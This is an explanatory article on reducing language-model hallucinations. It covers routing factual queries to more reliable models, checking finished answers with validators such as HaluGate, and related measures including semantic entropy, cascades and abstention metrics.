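# Routing Factual Questions to Models That Hallucinate Less, or Checking Answers Afterwards

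## What hallucination, routing and answer checking mean

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. It can answer factual questions, but some of its answers are wrong, and a reader may not notice because the false statements are as fluent as the true ones. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

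A company that offers a language model to the public can try to reduce factual errors without retraining the model. It can add a program that detects factual questions and sends them to a model that makes fewer mistakes. It can also add a program that checks each answer against evidence. Otherwise, it can rely on one model that looks up facts or answers "I don't know".

### The path of a request

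A query is factual if a good answer depends on facts about the world or about a supplied document. Asking a chatbot when the Eiffel Tower was built is a factual query, unlike asking for a poem about autumn.

The question first goes to a gate, a classifier that labels the request by whether it needs care with facts. The gate uses only the request, since no answer exists yet. Its label goes to a router, the program that chooses which model will answer. The models available to the router are called the roster. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes routing at this stage as "relying entirely on properties of the incoming query", though it notes that some routers also hold data on each model's cost, speed and speciality.

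The chosen model can still give a wrong answer, even after looking up the facts. *Token-Level Truth*, a blog post from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, gives a constructed example. The model calls a tool that searches a database of landmarks, and the tool returns the dates 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres for the Eiffel Tower. The model then replies that the tower was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall.

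The validator, a program that checks a finished answer for unsupported claims, comes last. It can compare "1950" with "1887–1889", which no earlier step in the path could do. The operator chooses what happens next. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a validator called HaluGate that can block the reply, attach a warning or just log the problem.

| Component | When it acts | What it has to work with |
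|---|---|---|
| Gate | Before the answer | The request |
| Router | Before the answer | The request, the gate's label, stored data about the models |
| Model | Writes the answer | The request, plus any documents or tool results |
| Validator | After the answer | The request, the answer and any evidence |

In the system of Liu and colleagues, the gate labels the request before the software fetches any documents, so the label cannot reflect whether the software found useful evidence. The label also determines whether the validator runs, so if the gate labels a factual query as creative, the answer is not checked. If the gate labels the query correctly but no document or tool result exists, the validator has nothing to compare the answer with, and the system can only mark the answer as unverified.

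Some designs combine routing with answer checking. A cascade, for example, sends the request to a cheap model, checks the answer, and passes the request to a stronger model if the answer looks poor. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLCascadeRouter*, point out that a cascade can change its choice of model after the answer arrives, unlike a router that decides only once. However, some requests then require paying for two or more models.

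### Two standards of error

The reply "1950" is wrong in two ways, because it is false and it contradicts the record that the tool returned. An answer can have either fault without the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A user asks where, according to the document, the games took place, and the model answers "Paris", which is true but not supported by the document. The answer "Mars" would have agreed with the document but been false.

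An unsupported claim is one that the available evidence does not establish, whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is either false or unsupported by its evidence. A figure for hallucination means little unless the reader knows which of these two faults the researchers counted.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, state the difference formally. They break an answer into claims and compare these with a reference text. Under the standard of support, which they call faithfulness, the answer fails if the reference does not establish every claim in it. Under the standard of truth, it fails only if some claim contradicts the reference, or if some specific assertion, such as a date or a name, is false. The two standards agree about a plain correct answer, about a wrong one,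 and about a correct answer with a false detail attached. They disagree when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference happens to omit. (The definition assumes that the reference is itself correct, as in a quiz with an answer key. The Mars document breaks that assumption.)

This disagreement changes results. Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers from three small models for truth, then had other language models label the same answers. When instructed to judge support, these graders marked many correct answers as hallucinations. Instructing them to judge truth brought their labels closer to the human ones for most pairings of grader and answering model.

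An unsupported addition can also be welcome. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) examines a machine summary that dated a London mayoral election to 2016. The news article never gave the year, but the year was right, and the human-written summary had added it as well. Such cases were rare. Over 90% of what the summarisers of that time added from outside the article was wrong, so lack of support was a good sign of falsehood. It is probably a weaker sign for today's models, which have absorbed far more facts.

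A citation can point to a real source that does not support the claim. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The claim cites a real paper with the correct details, but that paper requires answers that stay the same over time. A validator that checked only that the source exists would pass the claim.

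Some researchers judge answers against a third standard, the model's training data. If a model trained up to September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, Bang and colleagues count the answer as out of date and false, but not as a hallucination, because it matches its training data. Fan and colleagues accept the principle but find it hard to apply, since an answer that conflicts with Wikipedia may still agree with something else in the training data. The distinction matters little to a company serving the model, because the user gets a false answer either way. Sources also define the common terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination differently. Bang and colleagues call a contradiction of the supplied text intrinsic, while vLLM calls it extrinsic.

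Routing and checking tend to use different standards. A validator that compares an answer with supplied evidence tests whether the evidence supports the answer, so if the landmark database held the wrong dates, the validator would pass an answer that repeated them. A router that favours the model with the best score on general-knowledge questions is meant to make answers true more often on average, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer is true.

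### Wrong answers and missing answers

A model can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by replying that it does not know. An abstention is neither a correct answer nor a wrong one. Abstentions complicate comparisons of error rates, because the easiest way for a model to make fewer false statements is to answer fewer questions. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors.

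Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separate the two effects with two measures. Coverage is the share of questions that get an answer, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. They compare a model that answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly, with one that answers 80%, 90% of them correctly. Over 10,000 questions, the cautious model gives 5 wrong answers and 495 right ones, while the other gives 800 wrong and 7,200 right. The cautious model therefore ranks first by errors per question but last by correct answers. Neither ranking shows which model is better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones, since the less cautious model might do just as well if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

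Abstaining at random reduces the number of errors but not the risk. If a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong, withholding 20 answers at random removes about 6 wrong ones and 14 correct ones. That leaves 24 errors in 80 answers, which is still a risk of 30%. If 15 of the 20 withheld answers are wrong, the risk drops to 19%, and the user loses only 5 correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues note that, at a fixed coverage, risk can fall only if the system produces fewer wrong answers or gets better at picking which answers to withhold. A company faces much the same choice. Sending a question to a better model works by producing fewer wrong answers, and it need not involve withholding any. A validator that blocks replies works by picking which ones to withhold, and the user loses every correct reply it blocks.

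*KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about people, places and other entities, shows how much abstention can affect hallucination rates. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave a response that matched the entity's description for 38.80% of questions, but Llama's hallucination rate was 30.00% and Gemma's was 58.67%. The rates differed because Llama declined to answer about 31% of the questions and Gemma declined under 3%. On the same benchmark, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half, which would frustrate most users.

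Models do not readily abstain by default. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, compares them with other models. Most of the other open models and two of three frontier models guessed at almost every question they could not answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues blame the usual way of grading. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or an "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score.

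The remedy is to penalise wrong answers, and the size of the penalty determines when a guess is worthwhile. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one loses *t*, and an abstention scores zero. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering therefore scores better than abstaining, on average, only when *p* exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.85, a wrong answer loses 0.85 and a correct one earns 0.15, so the model should answer only when it is more than 85% likely to be right. A service that gives drug doses should have a high threshold and a trivia game a low one, so no single rate of abstention suits both.

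### Precision, recall and F1

Gates and validators are classifiers, and they can miss cases they should catch or raise false alarms. The table gives counts for a validator that checks 1,000 words of answers, 100 of which are in unsupported claims.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported words | 53 | 47 | 100 |
| Supported words | 26 | 874 | 900 |
| Total | 79 | 921 | 1,000 |

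Recall is the share of the cases it should find that the classifier does find, here 53 of 100, or 0.53. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, here 53 of 79, or 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.59. These values match those vLLM reports for its word-level detector alone, but the figure of 900 supported words is assumed for this example.

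The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts. A validator that flagged every word would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.10, so its F1 would be only 0.18. Plain accuracy can be high even for a validator that catches no errors. One that flagged nothing would judge 900 of the 1,000 words correctly, compared with 927 for the validator in the table.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. The validator in the table wrongly flags 26 of 900 supported words, or 2.9%. If a better model produced only 10 unsupported words in 1,000, the validator, at the same rates, would find about 5 of them and raise about 29 false alarms. Fewer than one flag in six would be correct. So a company that routes its factual queries to a better model should expect the same validator to become less precise.

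### Three positions and four questions

The case for choosing the model first is that a company that recognises factual queries can send them to whichever of its models errs least, so fewer false statements are produced. The case for checking afterwards is that only a finished answer can be compared with evidence, so effort should go into checking it, either before or after the user reads it. The case for relying on one model is that a strong model that abstains or searches when it lacks the facts makes a separate router and validator unnecessary.

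These positions differ on four questions. The first is whether a classifier can recognise fact-seeking requests from their wording. Routing depends on this, and so does any validator that runs only when a gate triggers it. The second is whether any model on the roster states fewer falsehoods for some reason other than answering less often. If none does, the router has no better model to send the question to. The third is which unsupported claims validators miss, especially when no evidence is available. The fourth is how much delay and expense each addition brings, and how many answers are lost, compared with putting the same effort into one model.

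## The case for choosing the model before it answers

A validator that catches a false date does not supply the correct one. The operator can then block the reply, show it with a warning, or pay for a second attempt, which makes the user wait. If another available model would have given the right date, sending the question to that model first prevents the error.

Choosing the model also takes little time. The neural classifiers in vLLM's router take 10 to 120 milliseconds, according to Liu and colleagues, and applying the operator's rules to their labels takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. The classifiers run in parallel, and the router skips any that no rule uses.

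Routing can only help if models fail on different questions, and they often do. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on 9,662 benchmark questions. On 61.5% of them, at least one model was right and at least one was not. The labels record only whether an answer was correct, so they do not distinguish invented answers from refusals.

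### Routing by type of request

The simplest router sends every factual query to one chosen model. vLLM Semantic Router's *Fact Check Signal Routing*, a guide for operators, gives a complete example:

1. A classifier labels the request. "What is the capital of France?" should get the label `needs_fact_check`, and "Write a story about dragons" should get `no_fact_check_needed`.
2. The software compares the label with the operator's rules. The example rule matches any request labelled `needs_fact_check`.
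3. The rule sends the request to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with its reasoning mode on.
4. The rule adds a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, which asks for accurate, verifiable information with sources where possible.
5. The rule switches on the validator.

vLLM Semantic Router's *Fact Check Signal*, a newer page of the documentation, recommends the signal to operators who want to handle factuality as a routing policy instead of repairing answers afterwards. The example rule does both, so the label does more than choose a model.

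Rules can combine signals with "and", "or" and "not", and by default the matching rule with the highest priority applies. A medical rule in the guide requires both the `needs_fact_check` label and a label for health topics. It would match "What are the symptoms of diabetes?" but not "Write a story about a doctor".

Requiring a query to meet several conditions can also leave factual queries unchecked. The guide's finance rule requires the `needs_fact_check` label and one of four keywords: "stock", "investment", "portfolio" or "dividend". The guide lists "What is the current P/E ratio of Apple?" as a question that this rule would verify, but it contains none of the four words, so it would go unchecked unless the operator had also written a broader rule.

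An operator can read and change such rules without training anything except the classifier. vLLM Semantic Router reports that the classifier is 80–90% accurate. But the operator has to know which model to name. The example doesn't show that gpt-oss-120b makes fewer false statements than the alternatives, and the rule sends that model every factual query, including those another model would answer better.

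### Routing by predicted success

A router can instead estimate, for each question, how well each model would answer it and at what cost. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, prove which choice is best when the operator has a fixed average budget. For a question *x*, the router should pick the model *i* with the highest value of

*q̂ᵢ*(*x*) − *λ* × *ĉᵢ*(*x*)

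Here *q̂ᵢ*(*x*) is the predicted quality of the model's answer, *ĉᵢ*(*x*) is its predicted cost, and *λ* is a weight that sets how much quality the operator will give up to save money. The operator tunes *λ* on a sample of questions until the average cost meets the budget.

Their example has two models. Model A costs 0.9 per question and model B costs 1.0, and *λ* is 1.

| Question | Model A | Model B | Choice |
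|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 | 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 | A |
| Code | 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 | 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 | B |
| Other | 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 | 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 | Tie |

In a tie, the router picks at random in fixed proportions, for example choosing A 70% of the time, which lets the operator spend exactly the budget. If *λ* falls to 0.5, the scores for the "other" questions become 0.35 and 0.40, and the router sends all of them to B. In general, the router sends a question to the more expensive model when that model's predicted gain in quality exceeds *λ* times the extra cost.

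The operator can define quality by any measure, and the choice affects how often the system hallucinates. Suppose model C has a 0.70 probability of answering a question correctly and 0.25 of answering wrongly, while model D has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.05. Both abstain otherwise. If quality means accuracy and the models cost the same, the router picks C, which is five times as likely to state a falsehood. If a correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and an abstention earns nothing, C's expected score is 0.45 and D's is 0.55, so the router picks D. Routers of this kind usually learn to predict only correctness, so an operator who wants fewer false statements may have to add the penalty for wrong answers.

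The formula also depends on good predictions. Dekoninck and colleagues tested this on RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers from 11 models, by adding random noise to the true quality and cost. They scored each method by the area under its quality-cost curve. With little noise, routing scored 83.3, compared with 70.5 for a baseline that mixed models regardless of the question. With a lot of noise, routing scored 72.5, losing most of its advantage over the baseline.

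Routers trained on real questions can still beat simple policies. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 16 routers over a pool of 18 open models. On general text tasks, which mix knowledge questions with mathematics and code, the best router scored 80.6, against 70.3 for always using the largest model. But the largest model is not always the strongest baseline. On average across text, memory, vision and time-series tasks, always using the largest model scored 38.7, a router that ranks models by an overall rating and ignores the question scored 44.7, and the best router that read the question scored 45.5. Much of that average gain could therefore come from using one better model for every question.

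### Reading a model's activations

The wording of a question may not show how hard it is for a particular model. Varshney and colleagues instead give the router activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. These come from an open model, called the encoder, during prefill, the stage when a model processes the whole request before writing anything. The router compresses the encoder's activations at the last piece of the question and feeds them to a small network, which estimates each candidate's probability of answering correctly. The router then picks a model using a weighted score like the one above.

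The encoder does not have to be one of the candidates. Activations from Qwen3.5-122B, an open model, gave the best predictions for all 11 leading models, including the closed ones.

The usual measure for such predictions is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly gets a higher score than one it answered wrongly. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The router averaged 0.856, against 0.804 for the best router that used only the text. It answered 76.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for the best single model, and cost 74.3% less than always using the most expensive model. Running the encoder added 0.79% to the total delay. The text-only router beat the best single model by 8.3 points, so an operator could get most of the improvement without using activations.

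Routing helps less when one model is already strong. In a newer pool that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the best single model scored 82.2% and routing added only 1.2 points. All the models were right on 52.5% of the questions, which left the router little to improve.

The router is less accurate on questions unlike those it was trained on. When Varshney and colleagues trained it on science and engineering questions and tested it on the humanities and social sciences, it lost only 0.74 points of accuracy. But when they removed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, from the training data, accuracy on that exam fell by 11.4 points, and the AUROC was just 0.637. A company would need training questions that resemble those its users ask.

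*Scout Before You Route* (2026) extends the method to the cost term. It uses activations from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict both whether each candidate will succeed and how long its answer will be. Varshney and colleagues predict cost from each model's median answer length, even though some questions need much longer answers than others. However, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) finds that simple probes, small classifiers trained on activations, predict a model's success less well when the model reasons at length before answering, as many current models do.

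### Semantic entropy

A model that gives three different birthdays for the same person must be wrong at least twice. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turn this kind of inconsistency into a number. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks words. They used ten answers per question.
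2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. An entailment model or a general language model makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings.

The formula is

SE(*x*) = − Σ *P*(*Cᵢ* | *x*) log *P*(*Cᵢ* | *x*)

where *P*(*Cᵢ* | *x*) is the probability that the answer to question *x* has meaning *Cᵢ*, and the sum runs over all the meanings found. The standard version estimates this probability from the probabilities the model assigns to its words. A "discrete" version uses the share of sampled answers in each group.

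Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that sometimes names the right target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes names a similar but wrong one. If six of ten answers gave one target and four gave the other, the discrete semantic entropy would be −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or about 0.67. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different meaning.

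In tests on trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and arithmetic, using open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, the measure predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings of one answer as different answers, scored 0.691.

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model makes consistently. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it ten times, the entropy is zero. The measure can also raise false alarms. When a Llama model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it replied "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The method put the two answers in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable.

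### The Confidence-Driven Router

Sampling ten answers to every question would cost more than sending the question to a better model. In *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation for Efficient LLM Routing*, Zhang, Mehradfar and colleagues (2025) avoid this with their Confidence-Driven Router, which uses semantic entropy only in training. They took about 12,000 questions, mostly factual ones from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, plus some arithmetic problems. For each question, they compared the semantic entropy of a strong model, GPT-4, with that of a weaker one, Mixtral-8x7B. If the relative difference exceeded a threshold, they labelled the model with the lower entropy the winner, and otherwise they labelled the question a tie. They then trained a small classifier to predict the winner from the question alone.

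Zhang, Mehradfar and colleagues built four versions of their router with different classifiers and compared them with random choice and two earlier routers. TO-Router learns from accuracy on benchmarks, and RouteLLM learns from people's votes between pairs of answers. The table gives the percentage of requests that had to go to GPT-4 to gain half of the possible improvement over Mixtral, so lower is better.

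| Test | Random | Best earlier router | Confidence-Driven, best version | Confidence-Driven, worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (open-ended requests) | 51.3 | 49.2 | 27.3 | 60.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 48.8 | 46.0 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 50.0 | 43.7 | 38.0 | 57.1 |

The best version beat the earlier routers on all three tests, but the worst did worse than chance on all three. The best version on GSM8K used a different classifier from the best on the other two, so an operator who had to choose one version in advance could expect worse results than those in the best column. On MMLU, the advantage nearly disappeared when the target was raised to 80% of the possible improvement. The best version sent 73.9% of requests to GPT-4 to reach that target, compared with 74.2% for the best version of RouteLLM. On MT-Bench it kept its lead, sending 55.6%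 of requests to GPT-4 compared with 78.4%.

None of these tests counts false statements, although the training questions were mainly factual. The training labels are also in doubt, because the paper's entropy formula takes a plain average of −log *P* over the groups, whereas Farquhar and colleagues weight each group by its probability. If a model puts probability 0.9 on one meaning and 0.1 on another, the plain average is 1.20, compared with 0.69 for an even split. The plain average therefore rates a model that gives the same answer 90% of the time as more uncertain than one that is evenly split. The weighted formula gives 0.33 and 0.69, correctly rating the even split as more uncertain.

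### DRIFT

Another way to avoid repeated sampling is to look for signs of uncertainty inside the model. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes probes that predict semantic entropy from a model's internal activations, or hidden states. In *DRIFT* (2026), Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues train a probe to predict correctness instead. The default model answers a set of questions, and GPT-4o marks each answer right or wrong against a reference. The probe learns to predict the mark from the activations that the question produces in one of the model's middle layers. Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest that the last layers may discard signs of uncertainty because choosing the next word does not require them.

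In use, the probe runs while the model starts to answer. If the predicted risk is low, the user gets that answer with no added delay. If it is high, the system passes the question to a stronger model or to a slower process, such as document search. *Confidence-Aware Routing for Large Language Model Reliability Enhancement* (Nandakishor M, 2025) proposes a finer division, in which medium-confidence questions go to document search, low-confidence questions to a larger model, and very low-confidence questions to a person.

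Bhatnagar and colleagues tested DRIFT with three small models (Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B) on four datasets: TriviaQA, NQ-Open (Google searches), WebQuestions (questions about people, places and other entities) and MMLU-Pro (professional and academic multiple-choice questions). The baselines were semantic entropy and HaloScope, another method that reads hidden states. DRIFT had the highest AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but that count includes results from a version that reads the finished answer. The version a router would use, which reads only the question, beat semantic entropy in 11 of the 12. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored between 0.82 and 0.87, while semantic entropy scored between 0.74 and 0.81.

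The gains for a router are less certain. Bhatnagar and colleagues report that Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 85.7% to 91.6% when they dropped the fifth of questions with the lowest predicted confidence. But their dataset statistics put Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA at 56.7%, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. They also report no test of a stronger model on the questions the probe flagged. Routing those questions may not improve accuracy as much as dropping them, because a question that is too hard for the small model may also be too hard for the large one. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) tests whether a small model's semantic entropy predicts that a larger model would improve the answer, and reports both positive and negative results across three benchmarks.

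### Cascades

A cascade tries a cheap model first. It usually scores confidence in that model's answer and passes the question to a stronger model if the score is below a threshold. A router that reads only the request has less information, but the user never waits for a second answer.

The routing formula also covers this decision. In an example from Dekoninck and colleagues, the cheap model has given a long answer with only 30% confidence. The system now predicts a quality of 0.3 for that answer and 0.6 for the stronger model's, at costs of 1 and 2. Stopping scores 0.3 − *λ*. Continuing scores 0.6 − 3*λ*, since the company pays for both models. With *λ* at 0.1, the system continues, because 0.3 is better than 0.2. With *λ* at 1, it returns the cheap model's answer. A simple threshold would depend only on the 30%, not on whether the stronger model was likely to do better.

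A cascade is worth its extra cost only if seeing the answer lets the system predict its quality much more accurately. Dekoninck and colleagues show this with two opposite cases. In software repair, where running tests shows whether a repair works, their cascade scored 53.2, while routing on the request scored 40.5, no better than mixing models blindly. For a mixture of mathematics and coding questions, with one specialist model for each, the type of question was enough to pick the right specialist, and routing scored 58.2 to the cascade's 48.7. They also combine the two methods in "cascade routing", which can start with any model and then move to any other. It matched or beat both methods in nearly every test, but its lead was only about a point when the system had to judge quality from the probabilities the models assigned to their words.

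Factual questions can resemble either case. A validator with a relevant document can check an answer against it, much as software tests check a repair. Without a document, the cascade depends on the model's confidence, which can be a poor guide. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) examines models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. In 91% of its test configurations, the entropy of the models' word choices was near zero whether the answer was right or wrong, so a threshold on entropy would accept almost every answer. Semantic entropy worked better. Passing questions to a capable model from a different family raised accuracy by 22% on average, compared with 6.8% for a larger model from the same family.

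Setting the threshold is also difficult. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) points out that an operator who promises at most 5% wrong answers cannot tell from the confidence scores alone where to set it. The operator has to search for the threshold on labelled questions, and repeat the search for each new pair of models. The paper instead proposes computing a set of plausible answers, built to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set holds a single answer, the cascade returns it. Otherwise, it passes the question to the next model.

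### Closed models

Many of the strongest models are closed, so a company can send them requests and read their replies but cannot inspect their internals. It therefore cannot use some of these methods on the closed models it might route questions to.

| Method | What it needs | Can it use closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| Request-type rule | The request | Yes |
| Predicted success, from text | Marked answers from each candidate | Yes |
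| Predicted success, from activations | Marked answers from each candidate, and one open encoder | Yes, as candidates |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers to the same question | Yes, in the discrete version |
| Confidence-Driven Router | Several answers per training question | Yes |
| DRIFT | Hidden layers of the model that answers first | Only as the stronger model |
| Cascade | A confidence score for the first answer | Yes, if the score needs no hidden data |

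Farquhar and colleagues introduced the discrete version of semantic entropy because GPT-4's word probabilities were unavailable at the time. A cascade can also ask the first model to state its confidence. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tests this on grading students' work, using stated confidence from 0 to 100. It tries 99 thresholds on 2,100 grading decisions and selects the cheapest one that keeps grading quality close to the large model's. If the small model states nearly the same confidence every time, there may be no such threshold.

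Routers that predict success from marked answers can also become outdated when the provider of a closed model updates it, because the old answers may no longer reflect how the model performs. The company then has to collect and mark new answers.

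## The case for checking the answer afterwards

A validator doesn't need graded answers from the models on the roster or access to their internals. It checks the finished text, so it also works with closed models. A company can keep the same validator when it adds a model or a provider updates one.

The finished text also contains the claims, and a model can make a false claim even when the question is easy. In vLLM's Eiffel Tower example, the tool has already returned the right dates, so a router would have little reason to choose a more expensive model.

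Comparing an answer with evidence is also easier than recalling the answer. A program with no stored information about the Eiffel Tower can still detect that an answer of 1950 conflicts with evidence giving 1887–1889, so a validator can be much smaller than the model it checks. vLLM built its validator from ModernBERT, a 149-million-parameter language model that labels text instead of writing it, rather than using a second large model as a judge. Such judges are slower, tend to favour long answers and answers in their own style, and can give different verdicts on the same input.

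### HaluGate

vLLM introduced its validator, HaluGate, in December 2025. It runs only on requests that the gate labels as factual, and it handles the Eiffel Tower answer as follows:

1. The software collects three texts: the tool's result as the evidence, the user's message as the question, and the model's reply as the answer. It stores the gate's label and the tool result until the reply arrives.
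2. A classifier called the detector reads all three texts together. It gives each token of the answer (a word or part of a word) a probability of being unsupported, and flags those above a threshold.
3. The software merges neighbouring flagged tokens into spans. Here the spans are "1950" and "500 meters".
4. An entailment model, which vLLM calls the explainer, compares each span with the evidence. It decides whether the evidence supports the span, contradicts it or leaves it open.

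| Verdict | Severity | What HaluGate does |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 4 | Reports an error |
| Left open | 2 | Reports the span as unverifiable |
| Supported | 0 | Drops the flag as a false alarm |

The evidence contradicts both spans, so HaluGate reports two contradictions and a severity of 4. If the model had added that Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower, the right verdict would be "left open". That claim is true, but HaluGate tests only whether the evidence supports it, and the record doesn't include the builder.

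The default thresholds for the three classifiers are 0.6 for the gate, 0.8 for the detector and 0.9 for the explainer. *LettuceDetect* (2025), which inspired the detector's design, uses 0.5 for detection. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but lets more unsupported claims through.

vLLM also tried to train a single model that would find unsupported tokens and say what was wrong with them. Its F1 was only 0.217, compared with 0.59 for a detector that only finds them. Adding the explainer can raise precision by removing false alarms. It cannot raise recall, because it never examines the text that the detector passed.

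*MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar and evaluates the assistant's answers using the same order of steps. The first model flagged almost every hallucination, but only 36–57% of its flags were correct, because it also flagged refusals and incomplete answers. A second model, GPT-5, then sorted the flags and kept only contradictions and unsupported additions.

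### HaluGate's three paths

What HaluGate does depends on the gate's label and on whether there is any evidence:

| Path | Request | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not factual | The answer passes unchecked |
| 2 | Factual, no tool result | The answer passes, marked as unverified |
| 3 | Factual, with a tool result | The detector and explainer check the answer |

The second path is the weakest. vLLM gives the example of a model that states, without calling any tool, that Einstein was born in 1900. HaluGate would mark this answer the same way as the correct one, 1879, so the mark does not help a user tell a right answer from a wrong one.

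The operator chooses how to handle unverified answers separately from detected hallucinations. According to *Hallucination Detection*, a page of vLLM Semantic Router's documentation, the software can add a hidden label to an unverified answer, show a warning or do nothing. The operator can block detected hallucinations, but not unverified answers. Blocking those would withhold every factual answer the model gave from memory, including the correct ones.

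So HaluGate is most useful where models routinely call tools or retrieve documents. Elsewhere, a validator has to get evidence from another source, such as other models or a search engine.

### Long documents

Even when evidence exists, it may be too long for the validator to process. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Fast and Faithful* that contracts often run to 15,000–30,000 tokens, while most small validators can process only about 8,000. A validator checking whether a contract allows termination with 30 days' notice may therefore miss the relevant clause.

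Splitting the document into chunks and checking the claim against each one separately does not fully solve this. One chunk may contain the notice period and another an exception to it, so the verdicts can conflict, and neither chunk alone is enough to judge the claim.

Liu, He and colleagues instead extended a ModernBERT-style model to read 32,000 tokens at once. They first rescaled how it represents word positions. The model then needed training on long texts. The usual task is to predict hidden words, which the model can often do from nearby words alone, so it can lose its ability to use distant ones.

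To prevent this, they hid words in the second half of a text that also appeared in the first half. In their example, an early passage says that the Space Shuttle Discovery deployed the Hubble telescope, and a much later sentence hides the shuttle's name. The model can recover it only by using the early passage. They also penalised changes to the model's most important weights:

Loss = prediction loss + (*λ*/2) Σ *Fᵢ*(*θᵢ* − *θᵢ*\*)²

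*θᵢ*\* is a weight before the new training, *θᵢ* is the same weight now, *Fᵢ* measures how important that weight was to the original model, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

On documents averaging about 17,500 tokens, the new validator found 55% of the hallucinations that the researchers had planted, compared with 6% for a validator limited to 8,000 tokens. On short documents, it did somewhat worse than a short-document validator, with a token-level F1 of 0.53 against 0.62. It also can't reliably use evidence across its whole context window. In a test where it had to predict a hidden word from a single distant clue, it did well when the clue was up to about 2,000 tokens away and struggled beyond 4,000.

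False alarms also affected the detector's training. Few tokens are hallucinated, so a common approach is to give those tokens more weight during training. Liu, He and colleagues found that this made the detector flag too much supported text, so they returned to the standard unweighted loss. Adding training sets in which 89–100% of answers contained hallucinations similarly increased false alarms.

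### Comparing several models' answers

Other models' answers can stand in for evidence when there is no document. Unlike semantic entropy, this can expose an error that one model makes every time, because a different model may not make it. Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, use this idea in a system called Finch-Zk:

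1. The system rewords the question in several ways and sends the versions to different models, collecting ten sample answers by default.
2. It splits the original answer into sentences. A judge model compares each sentence with each sample and scores the pair 0 if they agree, 1 if they conflict and 0.5 if the sample does not settle the matter.
3. It averages the scores for each sentence, giving more weight to samples it considers more reliable.
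4. A model corrects the sentences with middling or high scores, using a summary of the conflicts. It then revises the whole answer with the samples at hand.

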